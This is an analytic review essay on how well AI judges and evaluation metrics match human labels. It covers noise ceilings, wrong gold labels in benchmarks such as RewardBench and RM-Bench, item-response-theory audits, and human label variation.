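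Almost every metric's ranking of the systems was closer to the professionals' ranking than the contest raters' was. The comparison is fair because Freitag and colleagues measured metrics and raters against the same professionals, and neither had contributed to the professionals' scores. It favors the metrics a little, though, because the contest had collected less than one usable rating per segment on average, which made the raters' ranking a noisy measure of what they thought.

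These are the metrics' average rank correlations with each set of human scores, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for an identical ranking and −1 for a reversed one:

| Systems in the ranking | German, contest raters | German, professionals | Chinese, contest raters | Chinese, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translations only | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Human translations added | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

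When only machine translations are included, the metrics match the professionals' ratings much better than the contest raters' ratings. A team that had only the contest ratings would have underrated its metrics.

When the human translations are included, the metrics instead agree more with the contest raters than with the professionals. The professionals rated the human translations clearly above every machine translation, but the metrics didn't score them higher. Freitag and colleagues believe that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. The metrics may have had a similar bias, which would explain part of their agreement with the contest raters.

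The rankings are short, so these correlations are rough. With seven German machine systems, swapping two neighbours changes tau by almost 0.1. The metrics were also simpler than today's AI judges. Even so, the same metrics ranked machine translations better than the contest raters did, but failed to score the human translations above all the machine ones, even though they were better. A judge that beats individual people on one mix of answers may therefore not do so on another.

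### Predicting what a group thinks

On matters of opinion, a model can beat an individual by giving a steadier estimate of the group's average, even if it has no better judgment. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 online comments. At least 50 people from a given group, such as women, said whether they personally found each comment toxic, and the share who said yes was the target. A separate set of people and several language models then estimated that share without seeing any of the answers.

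Suppose 70% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's yes or no answer estimates that share as either 100% or 0%. The squared error is 0.3² with probability 0.7 and 0.7² with probability 0.3, or 0.21 on average. A model that always answers 50% has a squared error of 0.04. The average of five women's answers does slightly worse than the model (0.042), and the average of six does better (0.035).

The woman has no systematic bias as an estimator, because the answers of many women would average out at 70%. But she is only one sample from a group that disagrees. The model is biased by 20 points but doesn't vary. Amin and colleagues write the expected squared error of an average of k estimates as

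error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

V is the variance of a single estimate, and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. With few estimates, the error is mostly variance, so a low-variance model has the advantage. Only the last term shrinks as k grows, so with many estimates only the bias and the shared error remain.

The results fit this account. A single GPT estimate of the views of women, men or non-binary people had lower error than a single human estimate. The models' estimates varied less and were less biased, since people tended to underestimate how many would find a comment toxic. One model estimate of women's views was about as good as the average of three to five women's own answers.

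Averaging more people's estimates helped at first, but the gains then levelled off, as expected if people make some of the same errors. Asking the same model repeatedly helped little because it gave nearly the same answer each time.

"As good as three to five people" is a modest standard. For the comment that 70% of women find toxic, it corresponds to a typical error of about 20 to 26 points. Squared error also doesn't measure how often a model matches the majority label. The model that answers 50% has a lower squared error than one woman's answer, but it doesn't indicate which label the majority chose. Her answer matches the majority 70% of the time. The study shows why a model might predict group opinion well, but not that it would pick the majority label more often than a group member would.

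Belonging to the group did matter for people. Their errors rose when they estimated the views of another group, especially when women estimated men's. The models' error was fairly stable across groups, but several limits apply:

- On a second dataset, of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the error of the one model tested grew as the group became more specific. It was also generally higher for smaller racial groups.
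- When asked how men's and non-binary people's reactions to the same comment differed, people significantly outperformed most of the models.
- Some models did worse with step-by-step reasoning turned on. They drifted from estimating what people would say towards applying a definition of toxicity.
- The choice of model, and sometimes the wording of the prompt, changed the bias a lot. The choice of model could decide whether it beat people at all.

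The models' consistency seems to come largely from their later training. Amin and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found that it cut the variance of the models' estimates about tenfold but generally increased their bias. They warn that a model that consistently gives a wrong estimate can entrench a distorted view of a group.

Amin and colleagues' target is an opinion, so the majority label can't be wrong, though it could be if it were standing in for a correct answer.

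### When the majority disagrees with careful labels

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, had online workers compare pairs of messages that AI agents had written on a user's behalf. The workers marked whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task required. Tamber and colleagues also labelled 60 of the messages themselves with care, and treated those labels as gold. They then scored both the workers' majority label and four AI judges against them. The authors' own votes were not part of the majority, so this tests the majority as well as the judges:

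| Compared with the authors' labels (kappa) | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' majority label | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Average judge, without workers' annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Average judge, shown the annotations on the other message in the pair | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Average judge, shown the annotations on both messages | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Working alone, the judges did worse on average than the workers' majority. This contrasts with the studies in which judges beat people, although a majority of at least three people is harder to beat than one annotator. The best judge on leaks, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.59 alone and 0.67 after seeing the annotations on the other message, slightly above the majority. With only 60 messages, each kappa has a standard error of about 0.1, so such small differences mean little.

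The majority's own kappa of 0.62 matters more for anyone who uses majority labels as gold. Workers marked leaks in a little over half of the messages. If the authors marked leaks at a similar rate, they and the majority disagreed on about 11 of the 60 messages.

The workers had particular trouble spotting omissions because they saw the two messages but not the emails, files and stored memories that the agent had read. They usually noticed a missing detail only when the other message included it. Adding more workers wouldn't fix this, because they would all lack the same information.

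Still, the workers' majority label was more useful than their individual labels suggested. Pairs of workers had a kappa of only 0.12 on omissions, partly because they marked so few, but their majority had a kappa of 0.39 with the authors. The authors' labels are also open to dispute. Tamber and colleagues say that what counts as a leak depends on people's values and that careful raters draw the line on omissions in different places. Some of the 11 or so disagreements may come from the workers and the authors holding different views about privacy.

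## The view that wrong gold labels should be found and repaired

A team that corrects a judge's score for label noise estimates how many gold labels are wrong but leaves them in place. The third group of researchers would find and replace the wrong labels, and drop the items that have no right answer.

Supporters of repair point out that benchmark makers rarely recheck their labels after release, while the models tested on the benchmarks keep improving. Because human labelling is expensive, other teams build new benchmarks out of old ones and copy the labels along with the questions. If a label in the first benchmark is wrong, a good judge loses credit on every later benchmark that contains the item. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't help, because the noise ceiling depends on the share of wrong labels, not the number of items.

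### Label errors in older test sets

The precedent comes from ordinary machine learning. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. They predicted each item's label with a classifier that had not trained on that item. They used the predictions to estimate how often each class gets confused with each other class, and flagged the items whose labels looked least plausible. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items for the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

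On average, the workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged items were mislabeled. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten test sets, from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for a collection of quick sketches. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 labels (about 6%) were wrong.

These figures are minimums because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs, they found fault with 16% of the labels. Since about 89% of the photographs were unflagged, this raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%, with roughly 70% of the errors in unflagged photographs. Many of these faults were mild, though. The given label and another one both fitted 9.1% of the reviewed photographs. Neither fitted 3.7%, and a different label was clearly right for only 3.2%.

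Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the labels, and the overall ranking stayed largely the same. On the mislabelled photographs alone, however, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, came first at matching the original wrong labels and 29th at giving the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. This barely affected the overall ranking because photographs with a clear replacement label made up only 2.9% of the corrected test. If they had made up about 9%, ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50.

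The value of repairing labels depends on how much of the difference between two models comes from the mislabelled items. That share was small for image models that still got many ordinary photographs wrong. The best AI judges make far fewer ordinary mistakes, so I expect wrong labels to matter more for them.

### How item response theory finds wrong labels

Land and Bikel used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's characteristics. The test-takers were 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, and the questions were 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks (RewardBench, JudgeBench, RM-Bench and *RewardBench 2*) test AI judges, and the other three are multiple-choice exams in science and mathematics. RM-Bench presents the same answers in several writing styles, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025)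 built *RewardBench 2* as a harder successor to RewardBench.

The four-parameter version of the theory gives the probability that model m picks the gold label on item i:

P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) × σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other symbols are:

- θₘ is the model's ability, on a scale where the average model is at 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
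- bᵢ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- aᵢ is the item's discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is.
- cᵢ is the probability for a very weak model. It is about 0.5 if weak models guess between two answers.
- dᵢ is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model.

For an ordinary item, d is close to 1. If the gold label is wrong, a strong model sees which answer is better, picks it and misses the label, so d is close to 0. Take an invented pairwise item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5:

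| Model's ability | Chance of matching a correct label (d = 1) | Chance of matching a wrong label (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 51% | 49% |
| 0 (average) | 75% | 25% |
| 2 (strong) | 99% | 1% |

Weak models guess in both cases, so the difference shows only in the stronger models' answers. A very hard item with a correct label looks different from both columns, because most models guess and only the few strongest do better than chance.

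Bad labels would distort the ability estimates, so these have to be based on items with sound labels. Land and Bikel first removed 1,822 items that carried no usable signal, mostly because every language model gave the same answer. They then estimated the abilities from 16,300 items on which models that did well on the rest of the subset also tended to do well. With the abilities fixed, they fitted a, b, c and d separately for each of the 19,164 remaining items.

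The obvious next step is to rank items by d. This catches many of the wrong labels, but it gives only a coarse ranking. The fit put d at almost exactly 1 for 12,357 items and at almost exactly 0 for 151, so the ranking is full of ties. The fitting procedure can also settle on a bad solution, and it gave one mislabelled item a d of 0.73. Land and Bikel therefore fitted every item twice more, once with d forced to 0 and once with d forced to 1, and subtracted:

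Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Each ℓ is a log-likelihood averaged over the models, and it is higher when the curve gives a higher probability to what the models did. With d = 1 the curve rises with ability or stays flat, and with d = 0 it falls or stays flat. A positive Δℓ means stronger models were less likely to match the label. If ability makes no difference to whether models match an item's label, both curves fit about equally well and Δℓ is close to zero.

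### What the audit found

Δℓ was positive for 874 items. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments for and against each label and classify the label as correct, wrong or subjective, so their precision figures depend partly on one model's classifications. Excluding subjective items, 98% of the top 100 and 95% of the top 200 had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

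A team can get much of this signal without the theory. If it ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the label, 89% of the top 100 have wrong labels. The full method also needs many models. Its precision in the top 100 was 97% with 57 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven, where the simple count did slightly better.

The flagged items are spread very unevenly. These shares leave out the items that Land and Bikel removed before the fit:

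| Benchmark and subset | Basis of the gold label | Items flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat (hard) | Factual errors inserted into one answer | 112 of 349 | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | A program checks a stated constraint | 23 of 112 | 21% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | An exam's answer key | 14 of 97 | 14% |
| RewardBench, chat | Past win rates of the two models | 26 of 196 | 13% |
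| RM-Bench, code | Unit tests | 196 of 1,729 | 11% |
| RM-Bench, safety | Whether the answer refuses or complies | 125 of 2,432 | 5% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | Known final answer | 76 of 3,974 | 2% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | Known answers and unit tests | 4 of 1,120 | under 1% |

Most mathematics subsets are at 3% or less. The exceptions are small subsets in RewardBench 2 (13 of 147) and JudgeBench (3 of 41).

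Some of the shares overstate the number of bad labels. The precise-instruction items have constraints such as a keyword that must appear in the fifteenth sentence, and language models count badly. Land and Bikel found cases among these items in which the gold answer met the constraint best but the models preferred a more fluent one. RM-Bench accounts for 596 of the 874 flagged items partly because it makes several pairs out of each original pair, so one bad label can appear many times.

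If 81% of the 874 flagged items and 3% of the other 18,290 are bad, there are roughly 708 bad flagged items and 549 bad unflagged ones. Together they make up 6.6% of the items in the fit, and about 44% of the bad items are unflagged. If the removed items are also bad at the 3% rate, the total is 6.2% of all items. The four judge benchmarks must be somewhat worse than this average, because the three exams make up 30% of the items and have very few flags. Applying the same two rates to the judge benchmarks alone gives about 8%.

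As with ImageNet, a team that repaired every flagged label would still leave many bad ones, in this case on nearly 3% of the items. Some of the bad labels were on items that Land and Bikel removed. Every general language model in the panel rejected the gold label on 27 of the removed items, so those items couldn't help to tell strong models from weak ones. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be subjective.

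### Where the wrong labels come from

Land and Bikel also read more than 500 of the items with the highest scores. The most common cause of a bad label was the rule the benchmark's makers used to assign it. In RM-Bench's chat subsets, GPT-4o wrote a good answer, and the makers had errors inserted into it to produce a worse one. They then rewrote both answers in concise, detailed and heavily formatted styles. The hard subset pairs a concise good answer with a formatted bad one, to test whether a judge prefers style over substance.

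The rule fails when the concise version leaves out the substance. One item asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The gold answer restates the task in one sentence and contains no code, while the rejected answer contains a working program. A judge that picks the program is marked wrong, and in this subset the error looks like a bias towards long, formatted answers. A developer who trusted the score might train the judge to prefer useless short answers.

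Rules about code can fail too. A JavaScript item asks for a function that returns the counts of even and odd palindromes. The gold answer puts the two counts in round brackets, which makes JavaScript return only the second. The function is therefore wrong, but it had passed the benchmark's unit tests. The rejected answer returns both counts correctly.

RewardBench's rule of preferring the answer from the model with the better record is right on average, but not on every item. In one item, the prompt asked for a reply in the voice of a climber on the summit of Everest. The stronger model began by explaining that, as an AI, it has no emotions, while the weaker model answered as the climber.

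Other errors come from the source dataset. In one JudgeBench item, a hawk drops its prey from a height of 180 metres. The prey falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45, and the question asks how far it travels before it hits the ground. The problem originally comes from SciBench, a set of university science problems, which correctly gives the answer as 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, turned it into a question with ten options and marked 198.7 metres as correct, although 209.1 was still one of the options.

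JudgeBench then reused the question and its key. It pairs the gold answer, 198.7 metres, with an answer of 202.7 metres. Both answers set up the right integral and then guess its value. Tan and colleagues had a second model recheck each answer, but that protects against formatting problems, not a wrong key. A judge that works out the integral will find both answers wrong, and if it picks the closer one, its choice won't match the gold label.

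The last group of items has no single best answer. In one, the request is for an environmental charity's slogan, and the two responses are "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time" and "Preserving Nature's Symphony: Harmonizing for Wildlife Conservation". The first is the gold answer because the second was a reply to a reworded version of the request, but either is acceptable. Items like this are more common further down the ranking, which explains much of the drop in precision after the top 200.

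### How much room is left for strong judges

Bad labels matter more as judges improve, because they account for a growing share of a judge's apparent mistakes. Suppose 40 of 1,000 pairwise labels are wrong and judges make their own mistakes independently of them:

| Judge's true accuracy | Measured score | Items missed | Misses caused by a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.6% | 224 | 32 (14%) |
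| 90% | 86.8% | 132 | 36 (27%) |
| 98% | 94.2% | 58 | 39 (67%) |

A developer who reviews the first judge's misses will mostly find errors to fix in the judge, but two out of three of the third judge's misses are due to wrong gold labels in the benchmark.

RewardBench seems to have reached this stage by 2025. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, called it no longer relevant for the best reward models because the top ones scored above 95%. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that a simple judge built on GPT-4o scored above 97% on every coding subset, leaving room to improve on at most five of the 164 items in each. It scored above 90% on mathematics, leaving fewer than 45 items.

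The rates from the item-response audit suggest that little of that remaining room is real. Land and Bikel flagged 86 of the 2,652 RewardBench items they used. If 81% of those and 3% of the rest are bad, about 147 items, or 5.5%, are bad. A perfect judge would score 94.5% if all of them had the wrong label, and about 97% if all of them were toss-ups like the slogans. A model that scores above 95% may therefore have no room to improve, and a lead of a point or two over another such model may come entirely from bad items.

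This estimate is crude because the two rates are averages over seven benchmarks. RewardBench's labels may be cleaner than average, since annotators for *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) upheld 98% of 50 labels that the paper's best models often missed.

Repairing labels would also not fix every problem with RewardBench. Wang and colleagues point out that in its mathematics pairs, the correct answer often has a box around the final result, while the wrong answer puts the result under a heading. A reward model can learn to choose the boxed answer, so scores are too high even though the labels are correct.

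Researchers responded to the saturation mostly by building harder benchmarks. Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because they have to pick one answer out of four. These are the best scores on each subset that Malik and colleagues reported, next to the share of items that Land and Bikel flagged:

| RewardBench 2 subset | Check on the labels | Best score, 2025 | Flagged |
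|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | Program, then by hand | 66.3% | 21% |
| Factuality | Two language models must agree, with spot checks | 87.2% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Majority vote, then every item by hand | 89.8% | 9% |
| Safety | Scoring guides, then by hand | 96.9% | 7% |
| Focus (staying on topic) | The method by hand, not each item | 98.4% | 10% |

The subset with the most flags was one that people had checked by hand when the benchmark was new. The best models already scored close to full marks on safety and focus in the year the benchmark came out.

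The score of 98.4% on the focus subset is odd, because a judge that always picked the better answer could not reach it if most of the flagged labels there were wrong. Land and Bikel found that the reward model with that score agrees with wrong labels unusually often, but several others scored above 96%. So either many of the flagged labels on this subset are right, or reward models tend to follow the same rule as the people who made the subset. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, scored only 80.5%.

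### Checking the labels by hand

Having people relabel a benchmark is the natural way to repair it, but it can make the benchmark worse if the new annotators are less accurate than the old labels. Suppose 95% of the labels on 1,000 pairwise items are right, and a new annotator is right 85% of the time, whether or not the old label is right. The annotator will dispute about 185 labels. About 142 of those are right and 43 are wrong, so a team that accepted every change would triple the number of wrong labels, from 50 to 150.

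The same annotator is very useful on a list of suspicious items. If 80% of the labels on such a list are wrong, about 96% of the labels the annotator disputes are wrong. This is the main reason to let models choose which items people review. Doing so also saves a lot of work, since the 874 flagged items are only about 4% of the total.

Non-experts can be poor at checking labels, even on items made to have a clear answer. Findeis and colleagues made 100 pairs of long factual answers and put one to three false details into one answer of each pair. Three annotators called 18% of the pairs ties, and on the rest they agreed with the known label only 77% of the time. A re-annotation audit by these people would have made the benchmark worse. On ImageNet, by contrast, Northcutt and colleagues showed workers example photographs of both candidate labels. The workers found about as many errors among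 flagged items as experts did (42% and 41%), and took five seconds per photograph compared with the experts' 67.

Findeis and colleagues also checked a judge benchmark of their own. They took 116 school mathematics problems from GSM8K that GPT-4o had failed to solve and paired GPT-4o's answer to each with the official one, which they labelled as gold. This selection tends to collect wrong labels, because a correct solution is counted as a failure when the official answer is wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 problems with 10 wrong official answers, a model that solves 95% would appear to fail on about 60, and roughly one in six of those would be correct solutions marked wrong.

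Findeis and colleagues found wrong gold labels on only two of their 116 GSM8K problems, an error rate of 1.7%. Both were on published lists of GSM8K errors, and the researchers found no more mistakes when they solved the other 114 themselves. On those two problems, their judge, which could run code to check its arithmetic, consistently chose GPT-4o's correct answer and was marked wrong. Simpler judges sometimes matched the wrong label. Two problems can't move a score by more than 1.7 points, so the effect on their comparisons was small.

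*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that repair can change the gap between two judges by more than that. It compares a judge called JEV with GPT-6 on 400 items from RewardBench, 350 from JudgeBench and 240 from HaluEval, a test of spotting invented facts. A human reviewer relabelled the items on which either judge had disagreed with the gold label. With the new labels, the accuracy gap shifted in GPT-6's favour by 1.7 points in one case and 3.3 points in another. Developers often choose between judges on differences of this size.

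But this reviewer saw few of the items on which both judges had matched the gold label, so any wrong labels that both judges matched mostly went uncorrected. *JEV-as-a-Judge* therefore treats the corrected accuracies as a sensitivity analysis, not as new scores.

Some items can't be repaired because they have no single correct label. Northcutt and colleagues dropped photographs from their corrected test sets when the workers could not agree on one label. Similarly, Land and Bikel think that pairs like the two slogans are poor items for ranking models, though they may be usable as training data, where the noise averages out over many examples.

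## The view that disagreement between annotators is not error

The fourth group of researchers thinks that many items, like the two charity slogans, have no single correct label, and that a benchmark should record people's disagreement about them.

Plank (2022) named this position in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*. She defines human label variation as plausible variation in labels, as opposed to errors such as those caused by lapses in attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that two views can't both hold. A single gold label works for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?", on which nearly everyone agrees, but it works badly for "Is this comment toxic?" or for indirect answers. For example, if someone asks a friend whether everything is OK and the friend says "I'm just mad at my agent", an annotator could reasonably mark the reply as a yes or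 a no.

Plank objects that reducing annotations to a single label affects the data, the training and the evaluation. A gold label of "toxic" looks the same whether all five annotators chose it or only three did. Keeping only the items on which annotators agree wastes data, and she cites evidence that it can make trained models worse. She wants teams to publish every annotator's label, along with background information about the annotators where they can release it responsibly.

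### The ceiling when people hold different views

Suppose a share p of people prefer answer A, the rest prefer answer B, and nobody is making a mistake. A judge that picks A matches a randomly chosen person with probability p, and one that picks B does so with probability 1 − p. So

best possible score against one person = the larger of p and 1 − p

Two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Take a benchmark on which people split 95 to 5 on half the items and 60 to 40 on the other half:

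| | 95/5 items | 60/40 items | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people agree | 90.5% | 52.0% | 71.3% |
| Best judge against one person | 95.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| Best judge against a majority of three | 99.3% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
| Best judge against the majority of everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The judge gives the same answers in the last three rows, so its ceiling depends only on which gold label the team chose. On an item that splits annotators 60/40, a panel of three returns the less popular answer about 35% of the time because of who happened to be on the panel.

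If the team assumes that all the disagreement is error, its human–human agreement of 71.3% implies that annotators are right 82.6% of the time. Correcting for noisy labels then raises the judge's measured accuracy of 77.5% to an estimated true accuracy of 92%. The team would look for the remaining 8% of errors, although no judge could do better on these items.

### Telling views apart from slips

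The formula for two people who make mistakes also applies to two people with different views, with p in place of h. A 60/40 split on an item could mean that 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that A is correct and everyone errs 40% of the time. Each new annotator says A with probability 0.6 in both cases, so adding annotators won't show which explanation is right.

The same holds for the whole benchmark if annotators mislabel half the items 5% of the time and the rest 40% of the time. Checking how often three annotators all agree doesn't reveal the cause of disagreement either, because with two possible labels that rate can be calculated from pairwise agreement. Here it is 56.9% whatever the cause. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) avoids the question by taking the distribution of human labels as its target, whereas annotator-error models try to recover one hidden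 true label. We can't tell from one round of labels which target is right.

Having the same people label the items again later can help distinguish firm differences of opinion from random slips. If people hold firm views, everyone repeats their first label, while two different people still agree on only 52% of the 60/40 items. If the cause is random slips, people agree with their own earlier labels on those items only 52% of the time, no more often than with someone else's. On the English tweets of Mozetič and colleagues, annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other but were far from perfectly consistent, so both causes were probably at work.

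Having an annotator label the same item again doesn't reveal a mistake they make every time. An annotator who believes that the Sieve of Eratosthenes finds group generators will probably still believe it next month and give the same wrong label.

### Too few labels make the ceiling look too high

To calculate a ceiling from preference shares, a team needs p for each item. The obvious estimate is the share of annotators who chose the majority label, but this is badly biased with few annotators.

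Suppose annotators split 60/40 on an item. Three labels all agree 28% of the time, giving an observed majority share of 1, and split two to one the other 72% of the time, giving 0.667. The average is 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 0.667 = 0.76, although the true ceiling is 0.60. The estimate is too high because whichever answer is ahead in the sample counts as the popular one. With three labels, a judge at the true ceiling would therefore appear to have 16 points left to gain. With five labels the average is still 0.70, and it takes about 100 to bring it down to 0.60.

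*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates the error floor for GoEmotions, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could have when scored against one randomly chosen annotator. GoEmotions is a set of about 58,000 texts that people labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. The paper groups the emotions into seven classes. For each text, the floor is 1 minus the share of people who would choose the most popular label.

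| How Inoshita estimated the shares | Error floor |
|---|---|
| Observed shares, after removing estimated annotator noise | 19.7% |
| Observed shares at face value | 25.8% |
| NSB, an estimator designed for very small samples | 39.1% |

The main classifier that Inoshita tested had an error rate of 38.8%. About half of its errors are avoidable according to the first estimate, and none are according to the last.

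Inoshita also divided each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the floor and the other to score the classifier, so that the same quirks in the labels would not affect both numbers. The estimated share of the classifier's error that was unavoidable then ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator and the treatment of noise. Inoshita treats a share above 1 as a warning that the estimate may be off, not as a sign that the classifier is superhuman.

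The unavoidable share also depends on the classifier. With one estimator held fixed, it ran from 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini, which made the most errors, to 1.01 for the best of five classifiers.

Inoshita accepts only claims that hold under the least favourable combination of settings. Only one does, namely that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is unavoidable. This falls well short of showing that the benchmark leaves no room for improvement. I find the claim believable because annotators' label shares, taken at face value, already underestimate the unavoidable error, and removing noise from them lowers the estimate further. However, the claim depends on the noise model, which I discuss below.

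### When one person accepts several answers

A single annotator may also find more than one label reasonable, for instance if a comment is toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most benchmarks use forced choice, in which annotators pick one label, so there is no record of whether they would have accepted another. Annotators can instead mark every label they consider reasonable, which gives a response set.

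Take an invented comment and 100 annotators. Thirty would accept only "toxic", 40 only "not toxic", and 30 would accept either. If those last 30 divide evenly when they have to choose, the forced choices are 45 "toxic" and 55 "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues compare four ways of combining the ratings:

| What annotators give | How the team combines it | Result for this comment |
|---|---|---|
| One label | Most common label | Not toxic |
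| One label | Share choosing each label | Toxic 45%, not toxic 55% |
| Every label they accept | Labels that at least half accept | Both |
| Every label they accept | Share accepting each label | Toxic 60%, not toxic 70% |

Suppose annotators must choose one label for a comment, and 45% choose "toxic" and 55% choose "not toxic." A moderator who wants to remove anything that half of people could reasonably call toxic should remove the comment if enough of the 55% would also accept "toxic." The moderator should keep it if nobody accepts both labels, because then only 45% would call it toxic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which labels each annotator finds reasonable unless the task has an option for every combination, such as a "maybe" that annotators must use when both labels are reasonable.

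They then tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The judges handled doubtful cases very differently. When a judge gave a summary the negative label for fluency, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the positive label ranged from about 10% to 53% across models.

Guerdan and colleagues picked the best judge under each agreement measure, then tested how well it filtered outputs and estimated how common a property is. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first against response sets, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. For summary fluency, choosing the judge whose distribution of forced choices was closest to people's added 0.28 to the error in the estimated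 share of fluent summaries. On one sentence-inference task, both measures ranked the same judge first.

A large weakness of these results is that the human response sets are not real data. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a rate at which people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this rate over the range they had estimated for the judges. Which judge is "truly" best therefore depends on this assumption. Both jobs also define success by response sets, which favours a measure built on them. The proof doesn't have these problems and is the stronger part of the case.

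Their remedy needs both kinds of rating for only a fairly small number of items. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as complete response sets would. For teams that have only forced choices, they recommend using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the judge's distribution of labels is from people's. This worked about as well as response sets until the assumed rate reached 20% to 30%.

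### Splitting a judge's score by human consensus

If a benchmark already has several labels per item, a team can group the items by how far annotators agreed and report the judge's score for each group. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, did this with MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Each item has five human labels. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, an early 2024 model, and its label was the one it gave most often in 20 runs. Agreement is in Krippendorff's alpha except in the last column:

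| Items | Share of items | Between humans | Judge with human majority | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five annotators agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Overall, the judge looks as good as a person, but it contradicted all five annotators on 11% of the unanimous items. On SNLI, a similar dataset, it did so on 20%. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the disputed items make the judge look equal to a person when it is not. They also simulated a judge that labels at random. When enough items were disputed, its agreement with people appeared to be higher than people's agreement with each other.

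I think they overstate the gap on unanimous items. Human–human agreement there is 1.00 because they selected items on which everyone agreed, and a sixth annotator would sometimes have disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues used a fairer design, grouping texts by whether two of the researchers agreed and scoring the models against the third. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' agreement with the third researcher was about 0.89 where the other two agreed and 0.66 where they disagreed.

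Grouping items by how many annotators agreed can also show that contested labels aren't a judge's main problem. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Human agreement rose from 0.47 on items where two people chose the winning score to 0.69 on items where three or four did. The judge's agreement on the rating scale rose only from 0.34 to 0.38. Because the judge improved so little on items with firmer labels, most of its disagreement with the human ratings must have had another cause.

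One task in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* was to decide whether a chatbot maintained, softened, abandoned or replaced its claim after a user objected. A second expert labelled 100 of the 320 responses that the first had labelled. The AI judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between the two experts. The paper takes this as a sign that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between labels, not from the judge.

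The items on which both experts agreed also suggest a problem with the judge. It matched their label on only 44.9% of these items, compared with 84% to 96% on the other three tasks, which covered authority, social tone and evidence. When the paper merged the four labels into "kept the claim" and "dropped the claim", the 44.9% rose to 85.2%. So the judge could usually tell whether a chatbot had dropped its claim, but it drew the lines between the finer categories differently from both experts. A team that compared only 0.52 with 0.54 would miss this difference.

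The 100 responses also seem to have been unusually hard for the judge. The experts agreed on 69 of them, and the judge matched the experts on 31 of those (44.9%). Even if it had agreed with the first expert on all 31 disputed responses, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100, compared with 70.9% over the full 320.

For matters of taste, Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't need a single gold label. They group items by their median human rating, then pool the human ratings and the judge's ratings separately within each group. They measure the distance between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical.

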